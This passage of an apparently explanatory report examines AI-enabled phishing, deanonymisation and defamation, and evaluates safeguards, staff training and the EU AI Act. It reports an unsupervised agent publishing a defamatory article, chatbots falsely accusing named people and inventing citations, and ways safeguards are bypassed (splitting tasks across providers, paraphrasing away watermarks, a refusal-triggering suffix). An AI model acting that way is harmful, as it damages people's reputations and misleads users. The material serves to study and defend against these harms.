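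| Scam compounds | Interviews with three former workers | Fraud | Hard to trace from a victim's side | Theft, but the part due to AI is unknown |
| Attack on Shambaugh | Public activity record, the victim's account and an anonymous statement | Unknown | Operator still anonymous | Some readers believed false claims about him |
| Ars Technica quotations | The article and the editor's admission | No sign of intent to deceive | Named publication and reporter | False quotations online for two days, and a reporter lost his job |
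| Grok addresses | Journalists checked answers about 33 people | None in the test, but a stalker could ask the same questions | The company is known, but a victim cannot see who asked | None reported from the test |

The two cases turned out differently mainly because only one article could be traced to someone responsible. Shambaugh could complain to an editor about the false quotations, and the article containing them was removed within two days. With nobody to complain to about the agent's article, he could only publish his own account and ask the operator to contact him. Whether anyone had intended the attack mattered less to him, since an unsupervised agent could have damaged his reputation as much as a vindictive operator.

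### Why one attacker can now reach many people

Criminals used to have to choose between sending a crude message to thousands of people and a convincing one to a few. Czybik and colleagues put the cost of their 3,310 AI-personalised emails at about $150, or 45 cents for each of the 330 clicks. The researcher who wrote by hand spent 11 hours and 40 minutes on 100 emails and got 24 clicks, about one for every half hour of work. Writing to 100,000 people at that speed would take nearly 12,000 hours, about six years of full-time work, while the AI emails would cost roughly $4,500. A person's emails may be twice as effective, but one person can't write to nearly as many targets.

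After a victim clicks, the criminal still has to obtain a password or a payment. This often means answering the victim's questions, which the former scam workers used ChatGPT to do. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation could make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable, if the attacker recovers the cost of building the tool.

Shambaugh warns that one person with a hundred agents could defame thousands of people. No one has documented such a campaign, and most of the articles would attract far less attention than the one about him did. But an article can harm a private person without reaching a large audience. An applicant could be turned down for a job if a single employer finds the article, or if a chatbot retrieves it and repeats the accusations when the employer asks about the applicant.

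### Why reported incidents cannot give a rate

To calculate how often these harms occur, an investigator would need the number of incidents and the number of occasions on which one could have happened:

rate = incidents / opportunities

Neither number is available. Many victims never realise that an email deceived them, and those who do can rarely tell whether a model wrote it. Nobody knows how many tailored emails criminals send or how many agents can publish articles. Shambaugh's case became public partly because he recognised that an agent had written the article and had the time and skill to investigate it. Someone who thought an angry programmer had written it would not have reported an AI incident.

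Incident databases also count differently. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) lists six reports of the attack on Shambaugh, four of which are his own blog posts. The database treats the Ars Technica retraction as a separate incident, and the OECD's incident monitor lists the same affair in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026). Merging the two databases without removing duplicates would therefore give three incidents instead of two. Because the AI Incident Database relies on reports published elsewhere, a surge in its entries may also reflect greater press interest.

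Crime statistics cover more cases but have the same weakness. According to Heiding and colleagues, phishing reports to the FBI rose from about 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so much of the increase may be unrelated to language models. Francia and colleagues write that industry reports measure phishing too differently to establish whether attacks are becoming more targeted.

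An audit can produce a rate because the tester knows how many questions they asked. In the journalists' audit, Grok gave a correct current home address for 10 of 33 people, or 30%, with a 95% interval of 17% to 47%. This rate applies only to people like those the journalists chose. To find out whether a chatbot is becoming safer, an organisation could recruit a few hundred volunteers, ask the chatbot for their addresses every month, and record correct addresses, wrong addresses and refusals separately.

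## Technical safeguards and how well they work

A safeguard can act before someone publishes a text, when an outsider collects it, while a model writes an answer, or after the answer is written.

| Where it acts | Safeguard | What it stops | Main cost | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before publication | Deleting names and numbers | Searches for an explicit identifier | A little computing time | A test attacker still identifies the writer |
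| Before publication | Rewriting the text | Inference from clues | Lost detail | A stronger model guesses what the test model could not |
| At collection | Rate limits and logins | Bulk copying | Archives and researchers lose access | A planted test post turns up elsewhere |
| While answering | Refusals | Open requests to profile someone | Some legitimate work | The search log contains the name that the answer withholds |
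| While answering | Approved sources | Planted pages | Narrower coverage | Claims that appear in no approved page |
| While answering | Abstention | Guesses | Lost correct answers | Errors among confident answers |
| After the answer | Citation checks | Unsupported claims | Delay and lost true claims | A reader opens the page and cannot find the claim |
| After the answer | Name blocks | Statements that use the name | Everyone who shares the name | The falsehood returns under a nickname |
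| After the answer | Labels and watermarks | Doubt about who or what wrote a text | False alarms | Marked text passes the detector after light editing |

### Why deleting names is not enough

Redaction software usually combines two techniques. Pattern matching finds items with a fixed format, such as phone numbers, while named-entity recognition uses a trained model to find people, places and organisations. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) compares four designs on a sample system that turns résumés into profiles. Pattern matching alone caught 88.9% of the identifiers and missed every name it had not been given in advance. The three designs that used entity recognition caught all of them, and the fastest lengthened a language model call by only 0.15%.

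Removing every name from a text can still leave its writer identifiable. For *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) generated texts about 100 people from US census records. Each contained one direct identifier, such as a phone number, and five indirect ones, such as a job or a date of birth. After a tool had anonymised the text, GPT-4.1 tried to recover these details. The researchers counted a person as re-identified if GPT-4.1 recovered the direct identifier, or if the recovered details gave more than a one-in-five chance of picking the right person out of the US population.

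| Share of people re-identified | Standard wording | Unusual wording | Details only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anonymisation | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Presidio (Microsoft's free tool) | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Azure (Microsoft's cloud service) | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1, told to remove personal data | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Average of all the tools tested | 44% | 69% | 28% |

With standard wording, the tools usually removed the phone number, and most of the remaining risk came from the indirect details. Azure did best partly because it also deleted harmless words. In a smaller test, Presidio left 48% of people identifiable in English but 88% in Spanish. Krčo and colleagues deliberately chose people with unusual combinations of traits, so the table can be used to compare tools but not to estimate the risk to an average person.

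An attacker who can search the web does even better. Wen and Li ran Presidio on 143 of their invented interviews, in each of which at least one model had been able to identify the person. Presidio changed only 0.42% of the characters, and in 85% of the interviews at least one model still identified the person. A rare job, a project and a span of years can together identify someone without a name. Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, cutting the models' average success from 75% to 34%. But some models dismissed the resulting contradictions as transcription errors, and interviews full of false facts would be of little use to a researcher.

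### One model guesses, another rewrites

Staab and colleagues, who measured attribute inference in 2023, later proposed a defence that uses the same ability. It works in rounds:

1. An attacking model reads the text and guesses each attribute on a list, giving its reasons and its confidence.
2. A second model rewrites the passages behind those guesses. It might change "waiting for a hook turn" to "waiting to turn".
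3. A judge compares the new text with the original for readability, meaning and invented content.
4. The rounds continue until the attacking model has no confident guess left or the process reaches a set limit.

How well the method works depends heavily on the list of attributes it is given. When Krčo and colleagues listed all 15 kinds of detail that could appear in their texts, only 2% of people remained identifiable with standard wording. The figure was 44% with a random five of the 15 and 56% with Presidio's generic list. Adding ten irrelevant attributes to the full list raised the rate only to 8%, so a user who is unsure what to hide is better off listing too many attributes than too few.

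The method also requires a capable model, and most people can reach one only by sending their private text to another company. Small models that run on the user's own machine avoid this, but *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) warns that they can ruin the text's usefulness. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *GRASP*, trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, specifically for the task. It runs locally at about 1% of the cost of GPT-4o, whose rewrites supplied its initial training. During training, each rewrite earned a privacy score:

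privacy = α × (1 − share of attributes still guessed) + β × (1 − average confidence of those guesses)

The weights α and β add up to 1. If both are 0.5, and the attacker still guesses two of eight attributes with 60% confidence, the score is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.575.

A model trained on such a score will exploit any gap in it. A nearly empty text reveals nothing, so Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh rejected rewrites shorter than half the original. When they penalised only correct guesses, the model learned to disguise the clue just enough to mislead the attacker used in training, but a stronger attacker still recovered it, so they penalised every confident guess, right or wrong. Anyone buying such a tool should test it with a stronger model than the one the tool uses to check itself.

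### Whether people can protect their own text

People could do this editing themselves, but they are poor at seeing what needs to change. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 US adults short, invented online comments from the SynthPAI collection. A model could infer one of eight attributes from each comment. Participants recognised that attribute 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%). How often they used chatbots made no detectable difference.

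The researchers then revealed the attribute and asked participants to rewrite the comment so that a model could no longer infer it. They gave ChatGPT the same task and also tried Rescriber, a tool that finds personal information and either replaces it with a placeholder or makes it more general.

| Who rewrote the comment | Inference blocked |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 50% |
| Participants | 28% |
| Rescriber, placeholders | 24% |
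| Rescriber, more general wording | 12% |

The Rescriber figures cover only the 78% of comments in which it found something to change. Across all the comments, they would be about 19% and 9%. Rescriber is designed to remove explicit personal information, so this test went beyond its intended use. The participants' 28% is probably optimistic for everyday life, where nobody tells the writer which attribute is exposed.

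Most participants paraphrased, which seldom helped because it left the clue in the text. For the comment "MBA felt right; doors opened career-wise & personally!", one participant removed "career-wise" but left "MBA", so the model could still infer the degree. Another changed "MBA" to "my degree", which prevented the inference. In a sample of 124 rewrites, paraphrasing worked 37% of the time, deletion 63% and more general wording 67%. Wang and colleagues picked roughly equal numbers of successes and failures for this sample, so these rates are useful only for comparing strategies.

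### Privacy against meaning

*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines two defences. The first improves the guess-and-rewrite method by telling the rewriting model which words an attacker would rely on and how the attacker would reason from them. The table shows results with GPT-3.5 as both rewriter and attacker.

| | Attributes guessed correctly | Text quality (out of 100) |
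|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.6% | – |
| Earlier guess-and-rewrite method | 37.1% | 91.7 |
| Yan and colleagues' rewriting | 26.9% | 80.8 |

The quality score averages a model's ratings for meaning, readability and freedom from invented content. In one example, a man's comment about his teenage love of James Bond became praise for "famous movies", and "a bloke in Montreal" became "a person in a city". The attacker no longer guessed that he was male, but the comment was no longer about James Bond.

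The paper also reports a much smaller loss of quality with GPT-4o as the rewriter, 86.7 against 88.3 for the earlier method. However, the accuracy figures beside those scores match the ones listed elsewhere for text rewritten by GPT-3.5. When GPT-4o both rewrote and attacked the same comments, the earlier method protected them slightly better, with 25.7% of attributes guessed correctly against 26.7% for the new method. The new method did better on SynthPAI, with 33.9% guessed correctly against 41.9% for the earlier one.

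The second defence leaves the wording alone and appends a string of characters that makes the attacking model refuse to answer. Together, the two defences cut correct guesses from around 50% to below 5% on four open models. Finding a suitable string requires access to a model's internal probabilities, so Yan and colleagues could use only the rewriting against commercial models. The string also works less well if the attacker cleans the text first. On Llama 3.1, the string alone cut correct guesses from 57% to zero, but they rose to 34% after GPT-4o removed anything that looked odd. The rewriting is therefore the safer choice for a user who cannot know which model an attacker will use.

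### Limits on collecting data

To protect text that is already public, Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms limit how fast outsiders can request user data, detect automated copying and restrict bulk exports. These measures should slow an attacker who needs tens of thousands of candidate profiles. They do little to protect a single target, because reading a few hundred comments by one person looks like ordinary browsing.

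Outsiders may also find the same text elsewhere. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that three data-collection companies got around its barriers by copying Google's search results, opening almost three billion pages with Reddit content in two weeks of July 2025. To detect the copying, Reddit published a test post that only Google's crawler could reach. According to The Decoder, the post's content appeared in the AI search engine Perplexity within hours. The allegations remain unproven, but MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026) reports that the case can continue against Perplexity and one of the three companies. Any platform can use a similar test post to check its own barriers.

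Access limits also affect people with legitimate reasons to read the content. Engadget's *Reddit is restricting its availability to the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine* reports that this public archive can now save only Reddit's homepage, so an investigator may find no record of a deleted disinformation campaign. In August 2026, Social Media Today reported that Reddit would also hide more content from logged-out visitors.

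### Refusals

A model can refuse a request whose purpose is clear, such as a demand for a stranger's home address. Lermen and colleagues doubt that refusals can stop deanonymisation, because their system split the work into summarising profiles, searching for similar ones and ranking the results. A recruiter might ask a model to do any of these tasks for legitimate reasons. A provider that monitors whole accounts could notice thousands of such requests in sequence, but an attacker can divide them among several providers or run an open model privately.

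One model's refusals also have little effect if another model will answer. Krčo and colleagues found that GPT-5 often refused to guess personal attributes, so they used the older GPT-4.1 instead.

An organisation can at least instruct its own assistant not to identify people. Wen and Li tested such an instruction on the same 143 interviews, and it reduced average success at identification from 75% to 22%, more than any change to the text did. The effect varied widely between models. GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting fell from 95% to zero, while Llama 4 Maverick rose from 43% to 48%. The instruction can prevent an employee's routine question from exposing someone, but a stranger trying to identify people from the text would leave it out.

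When the models withheld a name, they had already retrieved it in 37% of cases, and 58% of these answers still described the person's distinguishing details. A tester who reads only the answers will miss the retrieval, so the test must include the search logs. It should also include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a user asking what strangers could learn from the user's own posts, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

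### Approved sources

To reduce false content, an organisation can restrict retrieval to pages it has vetted. A benefits office, for example, might let its chatbot answer only from the office's own website. This excludes planted pages such as those of the Pravda network, and staff can see which page to correct when an answer is wrong. But the chatbot cannot answer questions the pages do not cover, and it will repeat any outdated rules they contain.

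The Stanford Cyber Policy Center described a study of PolitiFact claims in which curated evidence helped models more than open web search did. That was close to a best case, since the evidence came from the fact-checkers whose verdicts the models had to match. Models can also give wrong answers when they have good documents. In 2024, Stanford researchers tested commercial legal research tools that draw on their vendors' own law libraries and found false or wrongly supported information in 17% to 33% of answers. Newer models may do better, but products still need testing even when vendors say they use only trusted sources.

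### When to abstain

The system can decline to answer if the approved pages lack an answer or the model's confidence is low. Developers can estimate confidence by asking the model the same question several times and measuring how often the answers agree. They then set a threshold below which the system declines.

Suppose two systems receive the same 1,000 questions. System A answers them all and makes 100 errors, while System B declines 200 and makes 30 errors.

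| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 900 | 770 |
| Wrong answers | 100 | 30 |
| Declined | 0 | 200 |
| Errors among answers given | 10% | 3.75% |

System B makes 70 fewer errors than System A but also gives 130 fewer correct answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and declining scores 0, A scores 900 − 100c and B scores 770 − 30c. The scores are equal when c = 130/70, or about 1.86.

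| Cost of a wrong answer | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a film recommendation) | 800 | 740 |
| 5 (a benefits deadline) | 400 | 620 |
| 20 (a drug dose) | −1,100 | 170 |

System A is better for low-stakes questions and System B for the rest. When the stakes are above 9, A does more harm than having no system at all. The same is true of B above about 26, so even B declines too few of the most dangerous questions.

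The better choice can depend on what happens after the system declines a question. If an adviser then answers at least 65% of the 200 declined questions correctly and makes no errors on the rest, B is better even when errors carry no penalty. If users give up and miss a benefit they are owed, declining also harms them. If each declined question loses half a point, B is better only when a wrong answer loses more than about 3.3 points.

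Benchmarks are usually scored by accuracy alone, which rewards guessing and hides this trade-off. OpenAI published an example in September 2025, using a test of short factual questions. Its o4-mini model declined to answer 1% of them, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. o4-mini was more accurate by this measure, but per 100 questions it gave only two more right answers and 49 more wrong ones.

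The same stated confidence can mean different things in different models, so the developer should set the threshold again after every model change and check errors about little-known people separately.

### Checking each claim against its citation

After the model writes an answer, software can split it into separate claims, fetch the page cited for each and use a second model to check whether the page supports the claim. The software then deletes or flags the claims that fail, and a trained person can review the serious ones.

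This check would have caught the claim of a lawsuit against Wolf River Electric if, as the company maintains, none of the linked pages mentioned one, but it would miss a false report that a newspaper had published. A checker can also approve a claim about the wrong person. In the German publishers' case, a page about the companies that really were under suspicion would have supported every word except the name. The software must also check that the page is about the same person or company as the claim.

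Strict checking also removes true statements. In the Times study of Google's AI Overviews, a filter that required full support would have withheld more than half of Gemini 3's correct answers. Such a filter is too strict for recipes but reasonable for accusations of crime, because an unsupported accusation can do far more damage than a missing one.

### Blocking statements about named people

A company that keeps receiving complaints about one person may stop its chatbot from writing that person's name. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and it unblocked the name. Several other names stayed blocked for a time, including that of Jonathan Turley, a law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of sexual harassment.

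Such a block is easy to add and takes effect at once, but it applies to everyone with the same name. If 500 people share a name and one of them has complained, the other 499 are blocked too. A teacher cannot get help with a report on a pupil of that name. An employer's software may fail on an applicant's CV, and the applicant may never learn why. A novelist is left out of the chatbot's reading lists. Anyone can also stop the chatbot from processing a document by putting a blocked name in it.

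The block may not protect the person who complained. A user can still get the same story by misspelling the name or by asking about "the law professor accused of harassment". Some users may also take the lack of an answer as a sign that the person has something to hide.

A narrower block covers only certain statements, such as accusations of crime, and uses details like occupation and town to work out which person the user means. It could let a true accusation through if a reliable page about the right person supports it. This takes more work than matching a name, and the block can still stop too much or too little. The operator should test the block with the complainant's name, common variants and several volunteers who share the name, and give each block a review date.

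### Labels and watermarks

A label tells readers that a model wrote a text, and a watermark lets software detect this later. Google, for example, adds a watermark called SynthID to text from Gemini. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves before each token, and the model slightly favours one half. Readers notice nothing, but a detector with the key can count the favoured tokens:

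z = (favoured tokens − T/2) / √(T/4)

T is the number of tokens, and a higher z is stronger evidence of a watermark. If 130 of 200 tokens come from the favoured half, z is 4.2. About one human-written text in 90,000 would score that high by chance. A 50-token post with the same 65% share scores only 2.1, which about one human-written post in 60 would reach. On a platform with a million such human-written posts, a detector that flagged scores of 2.1 or more would wrongly flag about 17,000. Watermarks are therefore least reliable on the short posts that fake accounts mostly write.

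Paraphrasing or translating a text replaces many of the tokens that a watermark favours, and someone running an open model can leave the watermark out. So a missing watermark is no evidence that a person wrote the text.

Labels and watermarks also don't show whether content is true, and a chatbot that identifies itself as an AI can still persuade people. Watermarks are more useful to investigators, who can use them to link hundreds of supposedly independent accounts to one company's model and ask that company for its logs.

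## Training staff

Most of these safeguards fail if an employee goes around them, for example by pasting a customer's file into a chatbot the company has never reviewed. Training is meant to build four habits:

- Staff keep personal and confidential data out of models that the organisation has not approved.
- They check an AI answer against a source before relying on it.
- They stay cautious when an unexpected request contains personal details, since a stranger can now gather those cheaply.
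- They report suspicious messages and errors quickly, including their own.

Researchers have tested resistance to phishing far more than the other habits, and the results are mostly discouraging.

### Recommendations without trials

*Transparency, Security, and Workplace Training & Awareness in the Age of Generative AI* (Vaishnav, Singh and Cornell, 2025) argues that staff need training about lesser-known public chatbots. Some employers have banned ChatGPT and Gemini, but their staff can still open alternatives with fewer restrictions. Vaishnav, Singh and Cornell got one of these, the free version of Gab AI, to write fraudulent business emails and malicious code. They conclude that organisations need frequent training and clear policies.

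Vaishnav and colleagues' demonstration is good evidence that the risk exists, but they did not train anyone, so they cannot show that training reduces it. A course might stop an employee from leaking a file by accident, but it is unlikely to deter one who wants to write malware.

Practitioners give similar advice. In Security Management's *Fake Faces, Real Damage*, Nick de Bont, a corporate security chief, warns that staff learn to look for spelling mistakes and odd addresses, so they may miss a well-written message from a supposed neighbour who names their cat and says it has been hurt. The law firm Lewis Silkin recommends exercises in which human resources, legal and communications teams respond together to a fabricated allegation. Both ideas are sensible, but neither source gives trial results.

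### The trial at UC San Diego Health

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight months of simulated phishing sent to 19,789 employees of a large US healthcare organisation. The organisation randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. In four groups, employees who clicked a link saw a training page, which was either static or interactive and either generic or adapted to the email. Those in the control group who clicked saw only an error message.

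The table gives the share who clicked on five of the ten emails, with the four trained groups averaged.

| Subject of the email | Control group | Trained groups | Difference per 1,000 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password reset | 1.62% | 1.88% | 3 more clicks |
| Shared medical document | 9.89% | 9.08% | 8 fewer |
| Building evacuation | 11.67% | 8.63% | 30 fewer |
| Traffic ticket | 20.39% | 18.27% | 21 fewer |
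| Vacation policy | 31.02% | 30.75% | 3 fewer |
| Average of all ten emails | 13.76% | 12.04% | 17 fewer |

The average difference of 1.7 is in percentage points. For every 1,000 staff who receive an email, training prevents about 17 clicks, and about 120 people still click. After adjusting for the email, the month and earlier clicks, Ho and colleagues found that training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5%. Applied to the control group's average, that would be about 11 fewer clicks per 1,000, so 17 may be an overestimate.

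Whether employees clicked depended far more on which email they received than on the training. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once, including hundreds who had not clicked on any of the first seven emails.

The effect was small partly because few people received much training. Only those who clicked saw a training page, typically about 10% of staff in a month. More than half of the visits to these pages lasted under ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of the sessions.

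Employees who completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking afterwards than those who started one but didn't finish. The session may have taught them something, or careful people may be more likely to finish. Ho and colleagues favour the first explanation because people who finished the static pages did no better. But finishing an interactive session required answering every question, so it probably selected for careful people more strongly than finishing a static page did.

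The organisation also required every employee to take an annual security course. Employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who were overdue. The study had no group that had never taken the course.

### Why phishing studies disagree

Earlier studies reported more positive results, partly because many tested volunteers in laboratories. Participants in one study that Ho and colleagues mention spent 15 minutes on the training, whereas employees interrupted at work close the page.

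Other studies lack an untrained group. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 European companies for a year. Anyone who fell for a simulated email had to complete a short course before returning to normal work. The share of simulated emails that fooled employees fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter, or 43 fewer per 1,000. That drop is two and a half times the difference at UC San Diego Health, but the rate might also have fallen without the course.

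Changing the test email alone can produce a larger drop in clicks. In Ho's control group, 31% clicked on the vacation email and 10% on the shared medical document. An organisation that sent the first in January and the second in June would see clicks fall by about two-thirds, even if it trained no one.

Tóth and colleagues also state that people who took the course after a mistake were 70% less likely to repeat it, but their data show only that about 70% of those who fell for one email did not fall for another. By their other figures, 35.5% of all employees fell for at least one email, and about 35% of those did so again. Employees who had already fallen for one email had fewer left to fall for, so the course may have helped, but the 70% figure does not measure its effect.

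Randomised trials in real workplaces have been less favourable. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain and colleagues tested voluntary training pages on about 14,000 employees over 15 months. Employees offered the pages did worse than those who were not. In a later trial, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), training helped slightly, but no more than an email warning of consequences for future failures. According to Ho and colleagues, that trial also suggests that making training compulsory does not make it more effective, which counts against Tóth's explanation.

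The design of the training page may matter. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) studied 17 campaigns sent to 19,341 university staff between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked in one campaign clicked in the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Most of this gap came from lasting differences between people, but clicking and then seeing the training page still raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, perhaps because nothing bad had happened after the first.

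That increase largely disappeared when the page included a call to report suspicious emails, an emotional appeal or simple rules. It was slightly larger when the page marked the warning signs in the email. Hydari and colleagues did not assign the pages at random, so other features of the campaigns may explain the differences. Still, a short page with a clear instruction to report is easy to try.

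Ho's and Hydari's studies both used emails from standard phishing-test software. Researchers have largely not measured how much training helps against AI-written messages based on the recipient's profile.

### Teaching people to check sources and spot manipulation

Source-checking lessons have a better record, though mostly in schools. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched historians, Stanford students and professional fact-checkers judge unfamiliar websites. The fact-checkers soon left each site to see what others said about it, a habit called lateral reading. The historians and students tended to stay on the site, and its appearance often misled them. In a 2022 study of 499 US high school students, Wineburg and colleagues found that six lessons in lateral reading improved students' judgment of online sources more than ordinary classes did.

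An employee learns more about whether an AI answer is correct by looking up its main claim elsewhere than by rereading it carefully, because a fluent answer contains few signs of its own errors. It is unknown whether office workers keep up this habit for months.

Another approach is to teach people to recognise manipulation before they encounter it. In 2022 Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues showed YouTube users short videos about techniques such as emotional language and false choices. Within about a day, viewers were roughly five percentage points better at identifying the technique in a test question. The study did not test whether they resisted real attempts to manipulate them.

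Such training can also make people suspicious of true information as well as false. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed studies of games that teach players about manipulation techniques, and found that players rated both true and false news as less reliable but did not get better at telling them apart. A test of staff, like an audit of a chatbot, therefore needs to include true items as well as false ones.

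Higher scores on an AI literacy scale are even weaker evidence. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who role-played the training of a language model scored 55.2 on the scale, compared with 51.4 for a control group, but their scores for detecting AI were not clearly higher.

### Relying on wrong answers

Professional knowledge only partly protects people from over-reliance, which means accepting an AI answer when it is wrong. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared experienced tutors with members of the public on teaching decisions. When the AI suggested a wrong answer without an explanation, the tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time and the public 76%. People who saw no AI suggestion made fewer mistakes on the same questions.

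Citations can make the problem worse. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a model's help, and their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. The table shows what they did when the model disagreed with them.

| | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: adopted the model's answer | 34% | 77% |
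| Physician right, model wrong: kept their own answer | 92% | 35% |

The physicians themselves judged whether a citation supported the answer. Someone already inclined to accept an answer may judge its source less critically, so the citation may not have caused the whole change. But the result is a warning for any course that only tells staff to "check that there is a source", because they also need to look for evidence against the answer.

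Explanations are not a reliable remedy either. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not prevent this. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites earlier work in which explanations increased trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while sources helped people reject wrong ones. This seems to conflict with the physicians' results. Sources probably help when they visibly contradict the answer and mislead when they appear to confirm it.

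*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the remedies into those that make users weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the system is. An example of the first kind is having staff write down their own answer before they see the model's. This takes time, so it makes most sense for decisions that could harm someone.

### Fabricated citations in professional work

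Lawyers learn to check citations early in their careers, yet many have filed invented ones. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers submitted a brief with six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and the reply was yes. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a lawsuit by an Alabama prisoner, Matthew Reeves, a partner at the firm Butler Snow, added citations from ChatGPT to two motions without checking them. He could not plead ignorance of the tool, since he admitted that he knew about its limitations and the firm's policy on AI. He also admitted that he had been in a hurry to file. The judge removed him from the case, along with two colleagues who had signed the motions without checking the citations.

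People can also miss errors when they do check. In a 2025 copyright case against Anthropic, the company's lawyers used Claude to format a reference to a real article. Claude gave the wrong title and authors, and the lawyers missed the mistake when they checked the reference manually. The link and publication details were correct, which made the rest look right.

Consultants have the same problem. In 2025 Deloitte delivered a report on welfare compliance to an Australian government department under a contract worth about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited academic works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a language model and agreed to repay part of the fee. It is less clear whether time pressure played a part in this case.

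We cannot tell from these cases how often checking fails, because nobody counts the documents whose writers caught the errors, but the cases do show that knowing the rule is not enough. Checking 40 references at three minutes each takes two hours, and a team without that time in its schedule will probably skip some. The organisation should therefore set aside the time and name one person, other than the writer, to open every reference and confirm that it supports the claim.

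### A curriculum by role

All staff need the basic habits, but recruiters and developers make different mistakes. Each task below uses invented people and documents, so no one's data is at risk.

| Role | Task | Pass test |
|---|---|---|
| All staff: messages | Sort 20 messages, ten genuine and ten fraudulent, some of which contain true personal details | Reports at least eight fraudulent messages and no more than two genuine ones |
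| All staff: data | Decide which of ten documents may go into an approved chatbot, a public one or neither | Puts no confidential document in the wrong place |
| Communications | In 45 minutes, check an AI-drafted statement with 12 references, of which two are invented and one does not support its claim | Finds all three and removes no more than one sound claim |
| Human resources | Review an AI summary of a job applicant that includes a guessed age, a guessed pregnancy and a namesake's conviction | Removes all three, uses none of them in the decision and reports the summary |
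| Developers | Write tests for a chatbot that has planted faults, such as revealing a user's illness or accusing a named person of a crime | The tests catch every planted fault and raise no alarm on a corrected version |

Someone who reports every message fails the first test, and someone who flips a coin for each one has about a 0.3% chance of passing. The communications task has a time limit because checking tends to fail near a deadline.

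Human resources staff should practise spotting routine requests that could unmask someone, such as asking an agent to compare an anonymous staff survey with personnel records. They should stop before the agent runs the comparison. Developers should rerun their tests after each model change, since a new version can reintroduce an old fault.

No trial has tested this curriculum, and the pass marks are only starting points. An organisation should try each task on a few experienced staff first. If they fail, the task may be unclear or too hard.

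### Measuring behaviour instead of attendance

To find out whether training has changed how staff work, the organisation has to observe their work, because a completion certificate shows only that they finished the course. It could take a random sample of AI-assisted documents each quarter and count the references that don't support the claims they are cited for. It could also count how often a filter blocks confidential text from being sent to a public chatbot, per 1,000 attempts to use one. The organisation should tell staff about this monitoring, and the filter should not store the text it blocks.

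The fairest way to test phishing training is to stagger it. The organisation trains a randomly chosen half of the staff in January and the rest in April. In March, it sends both halves the same simulated phishing emails.

A small organisation cannot detect a small effect this way. If 13.8% of untrained staff click, an organisation that sends one email needs about 6,000 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 1.7 percentage points. With 500 people in each half, the drop would have to be about 5.5 points for the same chance. Sending each person several emails would help, but less than sending the same number of emails to more people, because some employees click repeatedly.

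Reports deserve as much attention as clicks, because one early report can lead the security team to remove an email from every inbox. In Hydari's data, staff reported 5.6% of simulated emails. If each recipient reports independently at that rate, an email sent to 50 people has a 94% chance of being reported, compared with 6% for an email sent to a single clerk. Reporting therefore protects an organisation much better against mass campaigns than against tailored ones. The organisation should record the time to the first report as well as the reporting rate.

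Managers should not punish people for failing a simulation. Staff who fear discipline have a reason to hide a real mistake, even though reporting it quickly could limit the damage. UC San Diego Health assured its employees that their results would not affect their jobs.

### What Article 4 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 4 of the EU AI Act has applied since February 2, 2025, to organisations that develop AI systems (providers) or use them in their work (deployers). The original version required these organisations to take measures to ensure, as far as possible, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff, as Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025) explains.

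The EU has since weakened this duty. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), organisations must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff" and of contractors and others who operate or use AI systems on their behalf. Organisations must take into account these people's knowledge, experience, education and training, the context in which they will use the systems, and the people on whom they will use them. Under the new text, organisations need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Legislators justified the change by citing the burden on smaller businesses.

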